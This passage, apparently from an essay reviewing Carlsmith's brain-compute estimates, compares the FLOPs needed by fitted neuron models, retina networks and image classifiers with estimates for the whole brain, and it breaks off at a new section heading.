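Expressing the result in units instead of FLOPs makes it easy to misread. In *In the Spotlight*, ELSC, the team's research centre at the Hebrew University, equated one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 "point neurons". This fits the number of hidden units in five to seven layers of 128 units each. Multiplying Carlsmith's low figure for firing decisions, 1e13 FLOP/s, by 900 would give 9e15 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times less than 2e21. The difference arises because each unit in the fitted network has about 10,000 weights and applies all of them every millisecond.

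### A smaller model of the same cell

Beniaguev and his colleagues warned that their network gave only an upper limit on the cell's complexity, although they suspected the limit was fairly tight. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller model. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fitted the same data equally well with a model that had about 200 times fewer parameters, and then shrank it further.

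The ELM neuron model carries information forward in time, so it does not have to re-examine a long window of past activity at every step. It keeps a trace of each input, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades. It also has about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units uses the traces and the current values of the memory units to update the memory units. The model computes its predictions of voltage and spikes directly from the memory units.

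This version has 53,000 parameters. Spieler and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a common type of network with memory, which needed 266,000 parameters to reach the same standard. They also built the Branch-ELM, a version with 45 artificial branches that adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch before passing the totals to the small network. The Branch-ELM needed only 8,104 parameters, and a variant with 5,329 scored an AUC of 0.9915.

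Each millisecond, these models perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, plus about 2,500 FLOPs to update the fading traces. The Branch-ELM therefore uses about 19,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or 2e7 FLOP/s. The table scales this up as Carlsmith did. Its first row gives his very rough guess for running the detailed simulation, and its last row is for a point neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the same data.

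| Model of the cell | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | – | (target) | 1e13 | 1e24 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 1e7 | 0.991 | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2e7 | 2e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1e7 | 1e18 |
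| Point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3e6 | 3e17 |

The estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years, from 2e21 to 2e18, although nobody had learned anything new about the cell. The first figure mostly reflected the choice of network. A better network could lower the estimate again, and 2e18 is already below every energy ceiling.

The smaller models have two possible weaknesses. The Branch-ELM uses built-in information about which inputs are neighbours on the same dendrite, and its accuracy falls if the inputs are shuffled. Building this into a model of a real cell is reasonable, but it means the model did not learn the cell's structure by itself. Spieler and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same kind of random input they used in training, so it is unclear whether the ELM neuron would do better on unfamiliar input than the shallow networks in the earlier study, which did badly.

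The bottom row of the table shows how much the remaining compute depends on the counting method. Even a point neuron model needs 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, above Carlsmith's range, because this method processes all 1,278 inputs every millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived. The Branch-ELM needs only about seven times as much compute as the point neuron.

Much of that computation is avoidable. The cell received roughly 16 spikes per millisecond, so nearly 99% of its inputs were silent at any given step. In the 53,000-parameter ELM neuron, all the traces fade at the same rate, so a program could add each spike's effect to the 40 hidden units once, when it arrives, and let the sum fade. This would take 16 × 40 = 640 additions per millisecond instead of about 100,000 FLOPs, and the rest of the model needs about 3,400. The total would be 4e6 FLOP/s per cell, or 4e17 for the brain,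 which is four times the top of Carlsmith's range. This figure is calculated from the model's published dimensions, and no one has confirmed it by running such a program. Spieler and colleagues say only that an optimised version could need fewer FLOPs.

### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gave Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little to the computation required. He suggested that many dendritic effects amount to summing some of the neuron's inputs and applying a non-linear function to the result. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there cannot be more of these functions than inputs.

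Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear function. A point neuron adds up all its inputs and applies one function:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Now suppose the dendrites form ten sub-units. Each one adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function:

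10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The second neuron can perform more interesting computations with only 11% more FLOPs. Each sub-unit adds 11 FLOPs, so even one sub-unit per input would increase the total only about elevenfold.

The argument depends on branches having little contact with one another. In the seven-layer convolutional network, every channel receives signals from all 128 channels in the layer below, which a tree does not allow. Dendritic spikes that travel back through the branches let them communicate, though the tree shape still limits how much. Several experts found the argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. The Branch-ELM gives the argument some support, since it needs only seven times as much computation as a point neuron. But it is not a strict tree, because its small network mixes the totals from all 45 branches.

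Carlsmith also points out that this argument is limited, because the elevenfold cap applies to a model that performs a FLOP for every input at every time step, while his own estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, the neuron processes only about one spike per millisecond. Adding 100 or 1,000 dendritic functions that need updating every millisecond could then increase the computation required by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

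The ELM neuron shows the same effect. If only arriving spikes are counted, a point neuron would need roughly 20 FLOPs per millisecond to process the simulated cell's input, and the ELM neuron about 4,000. Dendrites appeared to add little computation in the table, but here they multiply it by 200. If the brain's tasks depend on this much dendritic detail, the low end of Carlsmith's range is too low, but the high end needs only a modest increase.

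### Teaching a neuron to recognise digits

A fitted model shows how much computation is enough to predict a neuron, but not whether the neuron does anything useful with its complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. In the 2021 version of their paper, they suggested first training the fitted network on the task, then trying to transfer what it had learned back to the detailed simulation of the cell, for example by changing the strength and position of its synapses.

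Carlsmith agrees that if a neuron succeeded at a task thought to require a very large network, this would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Without such a result, he objects that needing X to predict Y does not mean Y can do whatever X can do. For example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they can't use the hurricane as a supercomputer. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify handwritten digits.

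The way neurons learn is another reason for doubt. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in a real neuron mainly changes its synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the fitted network. The later layers represent the cell's fixed physics, although some other kinds of learning might alter them. Even in the first layer, the network has 35 × 128 = 4,480 adjustable weights for each input, while a synapse has a single strength. A neuron could therefore learn only a small part of what a network of that size can learn.

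#### Attempts in simulation

In his thesis, Beniaguev reports a modelled neuron that learned to recognise digits. He and three colleagues started from a point neuron and added two features. Each incoming axon makes several contacts at different places on the dendrites, and each contact has a brief or prolonged effect depending on its distance from the cell body. Strengthening some contacts and weakening others lets the neuron respond to the timing of spikes as well as to which axons they come from.

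The team first tested how many precisely timed output spikes each model could learn to produce in response to random input. A point neuron learned about 0.15 spikes per input axon, and the new model about 0.45. Three to five contacts per axon produced most of the gain, which is similar to the number anatomists find between connected pyramidal cells. They then converted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into patterns of spikes over time. The new model learned to recognise digits in this form, but the point neuron failed completely.

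This success does little to support the 2e21 estimate. The model's dendrites are linear, so it has none of the NMDA effects that made the seven-layer network necessary. It also lets contacts from the same axon have opposite effects, one raising the voltage and another lowering it, an assumption made to simplify the mathematics. Since such a simple model can recognise digits, a living neuron that did the same would not show that modelling it takes a lot of computation. Digit recognition is also a weak test, because a single layer of ten simple artificial units can correctly label about nine in ten of the original MNIST images.

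Beniaguev also tried to use the fitted network as the 2021 paper had suggested. He wanted the pyramidal cell to compute XOR, which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single unit that sums its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this. He used the fitted network to work out where on the dendrites to place the synapses. He calls this a first attempt and discusses technical problems with the approach.

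Other researchers have trained modelled neurons to sort patterns. Spieler and colleagues cite several such studies, including one from 2020 in which Toviah Moldwin and Idan Segev applied the perceptron, a learning rule for single artificial units, to a modelled pyramidal cell. They take these studies as evidence that a neuron can distinguish dozens to hundreds of input patterns. This is useful, but networks with millions of parameters can learn far more.

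Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on harder problems. One was to add two spoken digits encoded as spikes. Another, Pathfinder-X, was to determine whether a path connected two dots in an image presented one pixel at a time, a sequence of about 16,000 steps. The ELM neuron classified 77% of these images correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and several much larger networks did no better than that.

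But the versions that did well had 100 to 150 memory units, while the one that matched the pyramidal cell had about 20. On an easier version of the path problem, accuracy fell from about 72% with 150 memory units to 63% with 25 and 57% with 10. The training method also sends error signals backwards through every time step, which neuroscientists do not consider biologically plausible. Spieler and colleagues advise caution in using these results to judge what a real neuron can learn.

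#### The difficulty of testing living neurons

All these learning experiments used computer models. To repeat them on a living cell, researchers would have to deliver chosen patterns of spikes to many synapses while recording the cell's output. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, researchers could activate synapses one after another in a slice of tissue by using light to release a neurotransmitter at selected points on a dendrite. But they could not produce arbitrary patterns across a whole cell, or reliably measure the input that a neuron receives in a living brain.

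Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, told him there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a pattern of synaptic input into spikes. Druckmann doubted that detailed simulations such as the one Beniaguev and colleagues used capture everything a neuron does. A network that matches such a simulation perfectly would reproduce any mistake in it. Studies of the retina avoid part of this problem, because experimenters can control the light that enters it and record the spikes that come out.

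## Networks fitted to the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In humans it contains about 1e8 photoreceptors, which respond to light, and roughly 1e7 cells that combine and filter their signals. About 1e6 ganglion cells collect the results, and their axons form the optic nerve. The rest of the brain receives visual information only as spikes in these axons, so the retina's task is roughly known. It turns patterns of light into patterns of spikes.

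Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other part of the central nervous system. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, attributes this to the retina being self-contained, having clearly defined inputs and outputs, and keeping most of its function in a dish, where researchers can reach its cells with electrodes and drugs. The retina is also useful for testing brain-compute estimates because all of it works on the task. The task share is therefore close to 1, and a surprising result can't be attributed to a wrong guess about that share.

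### Four estimates of the retina's compute

Moravec's estimate for the whole brain started from the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats each ganglion cell as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and he took the retina to process about ten images per second:

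1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

People stop seeing separate images at roughly ten per second. Carlsmith notes that they can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, which would raise the total to 5e9.

Sarpeshkar instead counted synapses, allowing at least one multiplication for each of about 1e9 synapses 12 times a second, which gives at least 1e10 FLOP/s. This is the closest to a mechanistic prediction for the retina, although Carlsmith found little justification for the inputs. Carlsmith's own synapse count does not apply here because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most retinal neurons do not spike. They release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. His allowance of 1e2 to 1e6 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions is easier to apply, and for 1e8 neurons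 it gives 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

The other two estimates come from fitted models. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Stephen Baccus, one of the team, went through its cost with Carlsmith, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) records the details. The network's input is an image of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 successive moments, 10 milliseconds apart. Each unit in the first layer combines a patch of 15 × 15 pixels from all 40 moments. That makes 9,000 multiplications, about as many additions and one ReLU. For each 10-millisecond step, the cost of predicting 2,500 ganglion cells is:

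first layer: 10,368 units × 18,001 FLOPs = 1.87e8

second layer: 5,408 units × 1,937 FLOPs = 1.05e7

third layer: 2,500 ganglion cells × 10,816 FLOPs = 2.7e7

The total is 2.24e8 FLOPs per step, or 2.24e10 FLOP/s. This is about 1e7 per ganglion cell and 1e13 for the whole retina.

The result depends heavily on how many cells share the first two layers. Baccus's experiments typically involved 5 to 15 cells, and he could imagine scaling up to 2,500, one for each pixel. Carlsmith used 2,500 but was unsure how to choose the number. If only ten cells shared the layers, the same calculation would give 2e15 for the retina. The figure of 2,500 could also be too high, since in bright light the human retina has about five active photoreceptors for every ganglion cell, and more input would require more computation in the first layer.

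Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which feeds its units' outputs back in at the next step and so can remember earlier input without processing it again. They fitted it to ganglion cells from primates. It has two layers of 50 units and takes in a patch of 31 × 31 pixels every 0.83 milliseconds:

first layer: (961 pixels + 50 previous outputs) × 50 = 50,550 multiplications

second layer: (50 inputs + 50 previous outputs) × 50 = 5,000 multiplications

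Including the additions, the total is about 1.1e5 FLOPs per step, or 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that each ganglion cell would need its own network, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. Batty and colleagues shared their network between cells, so their approach may need less computation than this.

| Estimate | What it covers | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | FLOP/s for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
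| Moravec | Detecting edges and motion | 1e3 | 1e9 |
| Sarpeshkar | One multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second | 1e4 | at least 1e10 |
| Convolutional network | Predicting firing rates every 10 ms | 1e7 | 1e13 |
| Recurrent network | Predicting spikes every 0.83 ms | 1e8 | 1e14 |

### Where the gap comes from

The networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as Moravec estimated. Part of the gap comes from the number of steps per second, which is 10 for Moravec, 100 for the convolutional network and about 1,200 for the recurrent one. The rest comes from the number of operations per ganglion cell in each step, which is 100 for Moravec and about 1e5 for both networks. The tenfold difference between the two networks therefore comes almost entirely from the length of their steps.

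The networks require more computation partly because their task is harder. Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movement, while the networks had to reproduce the activity of particular cells. The retina also does much that Moravec left out. Some ganglion cells fire at the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the delay in the photoreceptors. Others respond when a flash is missing from a regular series, or when an object moves differently from its background. Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit.

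Modeling the retina with these extra functions need not take much more computation. Each ganglion cell performs only its own type's computation, so adding types does not multiply the work per cell. Carlsmith was somewhat surprised by the idea that, if Moravec was right about edges and motion, the missing functions could add four or five orders of magnitude. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate.

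Meister's model also suggests that the richer functions can require little computation. Its first stage represents bipolar cells, which carry signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. Each bipolar cell applies a linear filter to the light in a small area over a short time, then passes the result through a non-linear function, often much like a ReLU. Each ganglion cell adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells. Some versions add inhibition from amacrine cells, which connect cells sideways. With different filters and weights, the model explains most of the known responses, including those to approaching surfaces and to objects that move differently from their background.

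The model mostly treats neurons as point neurons, which bears on the dispute over dendrites. Some ganglion cells respond to movement in only one direction, and their dendrites produce spikes. But Meister argues that much of this selectivity comes from wiring, because the cells receive inhibition from amacrine cells on one side only. The main exception is inside those amacrine cells, where different branches detect different directions of motion. A modeller can treat each branch as a separate unit without simulating its ion channels.

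Baccus thought a model of the whole retina might need about one simple unit, made up of a linear filter and a threshold, for each cell, or perhaps one for every two or three of the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. If such a model performed one multiplication and one addition every 10 milliseconds for each of Sarpeshkar's 1e9 synapses, it would use 2e11 FLOP/s. This rough figure, for a model nobody has built, is a fiftieth of the estimate from the Baccus team's own network.

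The networks were research tools, and their size reflects what was convenient to train. Carlsmith points out that researchers had not shown models this large were necessary. He also notes that some image classifiers take in much larger colour images and need only about half as much compute at ten images per second. The convolutional network is inefficient because 39 of the 40 moments it processes at each step were also in the previous step's input. If each filter were a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a fixed time course, the network could apply the spatial pattern once to each new image, store the result and combine it with the 39 earlier ones. Each unit in the first layer would then need about 530 FLOPs instead of 18,000, and the total for the retina would fall about fivefold, to 2e12. Such filters are less flexible, so the predictions might get worse.

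Dividing Sarpeshkar's 1e10 by the convolutional network's 1e13 gives a compute ratio of 0.001. The task share cannot explain a ratio this low, so either his count is far too low or the network is far less efficient than the retina. The designs above that use less compute make the second explanation more likely, but they do not prove it, because no one has shown that they predict spikes equally well.

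### Accuracy and omissions

Like other neurons, ganglion cells vary in how they respond to the same stimulus, which limits how well any model can predict them. Carlsmith reports that the convolutional network's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, where the cells' own reliability was 0.8. According to Baccus, the network's correlation with the responses was 85 to 90% of the correlation between repeated trials. The recurrent network captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a cell's response that recurs when researchers repeat the stimulus. Squaring Baccus's percentages roughly converts them to shares of variance, 72 to 81%, so the two models seem about equally accurate. The comparison is loose because the teams used different species and measures.

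Baccus expected researchers in his field to agree that a successful model should predict each cell's responses as well as the cell's own repeated responses do, and should also reproduce the correlations between cells, which may carry information. His group had not yet tested its network on those correlations. He added that an average can hide serious mistakes, because a model that missed a tiger in the bushes might lose very little accuracy overall.

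Both networks also learned from a narrow range of small black-and-white images. Baccus's group had hardly tested dim light or sudden changes between bright and dim. The retina adapts to an enormous range of light levels, but neither network adapts at all. Adding this may take little computation. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture how photoreceptors adapt, and he did not expect it to change the total much. If each variable took 10 FLOPs to update every 10 milliseconds, the 5 million photoreceptors that work in bright light would need 1.5e10 FLOP/s. This is negligible compared with 1e13 FLOP/s, but 15 times Moravec's figure for the entire retina.

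The brain may not need much of this precision. Meister estimates that perception extracts only about 10 bits per second from an image, while the photoreceptors for bright light can transmit about a billion. A direct test would be to replace a person's retina with a model and test what they can see. When Carlsmith wrote, artificial retinas were still poor, mainly because engineers could not connect them properly to the optic nerve.

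A network can also predict the retina's responses accurately without working as the retina does. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, describe a network that correctly predicted responses to a missing flash. In 2019, researchers examined its internal units and suggested that the retina's response came from several types of bipolar cell with different timing. Experiments published in 2024 pointed instead to an amacrine cell whose synapses weaken with use. The network produced the same output in a different way, so its FLOPs did not measure what the real circuit does.

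### Retina models since 2020

Later work has mostly made the models more complex. The convolutional networks in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017), an early version of the approach, predicted responses almost as well as the cells' variability allowed, and clearly better than a single linear filter followed by a non-linear function. Adding recurrent connections let them adapt to contrast. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2021) also found that recurrent connections were important for predicting responses to complex moving scenes. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) extended the approach to colour, using a network to search for the moving, coloured stimuli that most excite ganglion cells in mice.

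Virgili and Marre conclude that two layers are often enough for still images, but that moving natural scenes seem to require at least three. Deep networks are the most successful models for these scenes, though simpler models have sometimes matched them. The models have gained parameters as researchers moved from flashes and bars towards natural scenes.

The growth in compute is harder to estimate, because Virgili and Marre discuss complexity in layers and parameters, and neither translates directly into FLOPs. The first layer of Baccus's network has only 72,000 filter weights, but it applies each one at 1,296 positions in the image, which takes 9e7 multiplications per step. Compute can therefore grow without any new parameters, and adding parameters may increase it only slightly. For the simulated pyramidal cell, successive teams fitted the same data equally well with less compute, but there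 is no comparable record for retina models.

Making the models more complex has not made them reliable outside their training data. Virgili and Marre report that accuracy often drops on unfamiliar kinds of stimulus, and they name the models' lack of adaptation as a fundamental reason. They expect detailed wiring diagrams to help by ruling out many possible models. Baccus thought adding a few non-linear mechanisms from real cells could make his networks simpler. If they are right, a better model of the retina could need less computation.

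### Scaling up to the brain

To scale an estimate for the retina up to the brain, researchers have to decide how many retinas' worth of computation the brain contains. Carlsmith compares several ways of choosing this factor, and the table applies his factors to all four estimates.

| Basis | Brain relative to retina | Moravec (1e9) | Sarpeshkar (1e10) | Convolutional network (1e13) | Recurrent network (1e14) |
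|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e13 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e13 to 1e15 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

Even the retina's weight is uncertain. Moravec later put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, and this difference accounts for most of the range in the row for mass.

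Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume, using a factor of 1e5, and estimated the brain's computing power at 1e14 instructions per second. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and several critics, Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different in structure to compare by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Using that smaller factor would lower the estimate to 1e12 to 1e13, but Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. His separate estimate, based on the number of connections between groups of cortical neurons, was higher than Moravec's, at 1e16.

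Moravec replied that counting neurons is misleading because two small neurons can take the same material and energy as one twice as large. He expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. One neuron with 10,000 synapses, he suggested, might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina could be unusual because it has to be thin and transparent, which might have led to especially dense computation or might have ruled out better designs.

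Synapses are arguably the most natural basis for scaling up the fitted networks, because nearly all of the networks' computation is multiplying inputs by weights. The retina has about ten synapses per neuron by Sarpeshkar's count, compared with thousands in the brain as a whole, so scaling by neurons would leave out most of the brain's connections. But scaling the recurrent network by synapses gives 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s, which reaches or exceeds the stricter energy ceilings. This is another sign that the network uses more computation than the retina's task requires. Scaling Sarpeshkar's figure by synapses avoids that problem, but it isn't a test, because it amounts to multiplying the brain's synapse count by 12 FLOP/s.

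Moravec checked his estimate for the whole brain against the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated moves at a speed equivalent to 3e12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he chose that fraction without any measurement, and a different choice would have supported a different estimate.

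### How far the retina resembles the cortex

Carlsmith reports that several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Baccus said "maybe" when asked whether modeling a cortical neuron would take about as much compute as modeling a retinal one. He said the cortex probably performs many of the same operations, such as adjusting to changes in its input and removing redundant information.

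The retina also weakens the case for a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power, which rests on Wärnberg and Kumar's suggestion that about ten variables capture a local network's activity. Meister argues that a few variables plainly cannot describe the retina's activity, because its million output cells carry different information about different parts of the image. He says the same of the early visual cortex, and suspects that activity elsewhere looks simple partly because experiments test only a few variables at a time.

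Other differences make it uncertain whether results from the retina apply to the rest of the brain. The retina is specialised for one set of tasks and probably changes less with experience. The fitted networks have fixed weights once training ends, so counting their operations leaves out any computation for learning. Retinal neurons also have fewer connections, and some of the dendritic effects found in large cortical cells may be missing or weaker. The success of simple models in the retina may itself be unrepresentative, since researchers have made most progress where inputs and outputs are easiest to measure.

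Baccus thought feedback might be the most difficult difference between the retina and the cortex to model. Signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, and models without feedback do well. Cortical regions constantly send signals back to one another, which could make spike timing important to the millisecond. A model that averages over 10 milliseconds would then be inadequate, and running the same network in one-millisecond steps would take ten times as much computation. He still expected modellers could keep track of the timing without simulating the biology in detail.

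## Networks compared with the visual cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. One of the main routes onward, the ventral stream, runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Neuroscientists think it plays a key role in recognising objects. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, V4 neurons to curves, textures and colours, and many IT neurons to objects or faces.

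Artificial networks called image classifiers also recognise objects. A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "teapot". Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels from 1,000 categories.

Researchers compare classifiers with the visual cortex in two ways. They check whether a classifier labels pictures as accurately as people do. They also show the same pictures to a classifier and an animal, and test how well the classifier's internal units predict the activity of the animal's neurons. The first comparison shows whether the functional method can use the classifier's FLOPs, and the second helps show whether the classifier and the cortex do similar work.

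### An estimate from an image classifier

Carlsmith applied the functional method to EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that its designers built to use few FLOPs. On ImageNet, the correct label is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. He cites a person who managed 94.9% on the same kind of test. The network uses about 1e9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, though choosing ImageNet labels takes them much longer, so matching their pace requires 1e10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then

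whole brain = 1e10 FLOP/s × correction / task share

The task share depends on how many neurons the visual cortex has and how much of its capacity goes to the kind of task the classifier does, and both are uncertain. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, or 1 to 10% of the brain's total, with 3e8 to 3e9 of them in V1. His guesses for the capacity used range from 1% of V1 to 10% of the visual cortex.

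The correction accounts for things people can do that the classifier cannot. A factor of 10 covers the more detailed input to human vision, since the optic nerve has a million fibres and the classifier takes only about 150,000 input values. A factor of 100 is roughly how much more computation is needed to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that does better on unfamiliar photographs. For the highest case he adds another factor of 10, which he admits he made up.

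| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the cortex at work on the task | 10% of visual cortex | 1% of visual cortex | 1% of V1 |
| Task share of the whole brain | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| Correction | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Whole-brain estimate, FLOP/s | 1e13–1e14 | 1e15–1e16 | 3e16–3e17 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 30,000. Uncertain neuron counts contribute a factor of 10, the guess about how much of the cortex is at work contributes about 30, and the correction contributes 100. Better anatomical data could narrow the first factor, but the other two are guesses about what the cortex does and how much computation human vision would require. The classifier's FLOPs are the only quantity that engineers can calculate precisely, and they don't widen the range.

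The choice of classifier matters too, although the table does not show it. An online post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, uses CoAtNet-7, which takes 2.6e12 FLOPs per image, or 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. The post compares it with the whole of V1, taken as 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and makes no correction:

(8.6e10 / 2.8e8) × 2.6e12 × 10 = 8e15 FLOP/s

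This is close to Carlsmith's middle estimate, but only because two differences nearly cancel. The post starts from 26 times as much compute as his corrected figure and divides by a task share 3 to 30 times as large. If it had used EfficientNet-B2, its estimate would have been about 3e12.

Other reasonable choices would also change the estimate. Using EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture as well as naming them, would raise it, because that network uses 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2. Leaving out multiplications by zero, much as the mechanistic method leaves out synapses that receive no spike, would lower it by a factor of 2 to 50. Carlsmith cites the chip maker Cerebras, which put the share of such multiplications at 50 to 98% on ordinary hardware.

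The comparison can hardly test a brain-compute estimate because its inputs are so uncertain. Suppose the estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s and a person takes a tenth of a second per image. The compute ratio is 100 with the largest task share and the smallest correction in the table, which makes the estimate look far too high, but 0.003 with the smallest share and the largest correction, which makes it look far too low.

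To get a total well above 1e17, Carlsmith would have to assume that modelling 1% of V1 takes about a thousand times as many FLOPs as running EfficientNet-B2. He takes this as slight evidence that his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 is not much too low.

### The task-share problem

The guesses about task share assume that some portion of the visual cortex works on classification. Carlsmith reports that several experts doubted brain regions specialise this neatly. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to pictures also reflect how the animal is moving, and their response to the same picture changes with where the mouse seems to think it is in a virtual maze. Human V1 can fill in the missing steps of an interrupted movement, which a simple classifier cannot do. Some of this may not apply to primates. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) note in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical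 neurons* that the behavioural signals found in mouse V1 do not appear to be present in monkey V1.

Recordings offer one rough way to put a number on the share. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkey V1. In only about half of them did the picture account for more than 15% of the variation in firing, and in those the average was 28%. Networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that part. Multiplying the three figures gives

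0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07

Carlsmith mentions this 7% as a possible anchor but does not rely on it. The figure measures how much of V1's activity a classifier can predict, which may differ from the fraction of V1's capacity that a classifier could replace. For instance, a neuron that tracks depth might respond partly to the same edges as a classifier's units while doing a different job.

There may be no true figure for the share of the visual cortex's tasks that classifiers perform, in which case more data would not help. Carlsmith adapts an analogy from his colleague Nick Beckstead and asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both move loads along the ground, but a horse's legs also jump, balance and climb, and it is unclear that any fraction is right, even "at least a millionth". Classifiers and the visual cortex may be related in the same way.

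After collecting most of the numbers, the CoAtNet-7 post similarly rejects its starting assumption that an existing algorithm covers what a brain region does. The eye has about 120 million rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, while the classifier receives a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also assembles a scene from several glances, builds something like a three-dimensional model and follows how things change.

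Even for image classification alone, "human level" is hard to define. People can probably recognise more than 10,000 categories, including very specific ones such as a favourite mug. Carlsmith cites a 2019 test in which networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45% on photographs chosen to avoid the usual biases of image collections. In a 2018 study that showed pictures for a fifth of a second, networks beat people by more than five percentage points on ordinary images, but people generally did better on distorted ones.

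He still considers object recognition a better basis for comparison than most tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head uses a lot of the brain, though a computer needs only one FLOP. Humans evolved under little pressure to do arithmetic efficiently, but under strong pressure to spot food and predators.

### Predicting neurons from a classifier

The comparison between a classifier and the cortex would have a firmer basis if the two processed pictures in similar ways. To test whether they do, researchers show a monkey hundreds or thousands of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They give a classifier the same pictures and record the activity of the units in one of its layers. For each neuron, they use regression to find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches its responses to most of the pictures. They then use that sum to predict the neuron's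 responses to the remaining pictures. The score for these predictions is adjusted for the neuron's own variability.

The classifier's weights stay fixed, so a good prediction suggests that the network has learned some of the same features as the cortex without being trained on neural data.

Yamins and colleagues published an influential early result in 2014. According to Carlsmith, the top layer of their network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best alternative, and the layer below it predicted 51.7% in V4. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues found that a classifier could predict 51.6% in V1, and that a three-layer network they trained directly on the neurons' responses did about as well, at 49.8%.

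More accurate classifiers also tended to predict neurons' responses better, though Carlsmith noted that this relationship weakened among the most accurate ones. If it had held, larger classifiers would have kept improving as models of the cortex, and the compute they needed would have been evidence of how much the cortex requires.

### The effect of more training compute

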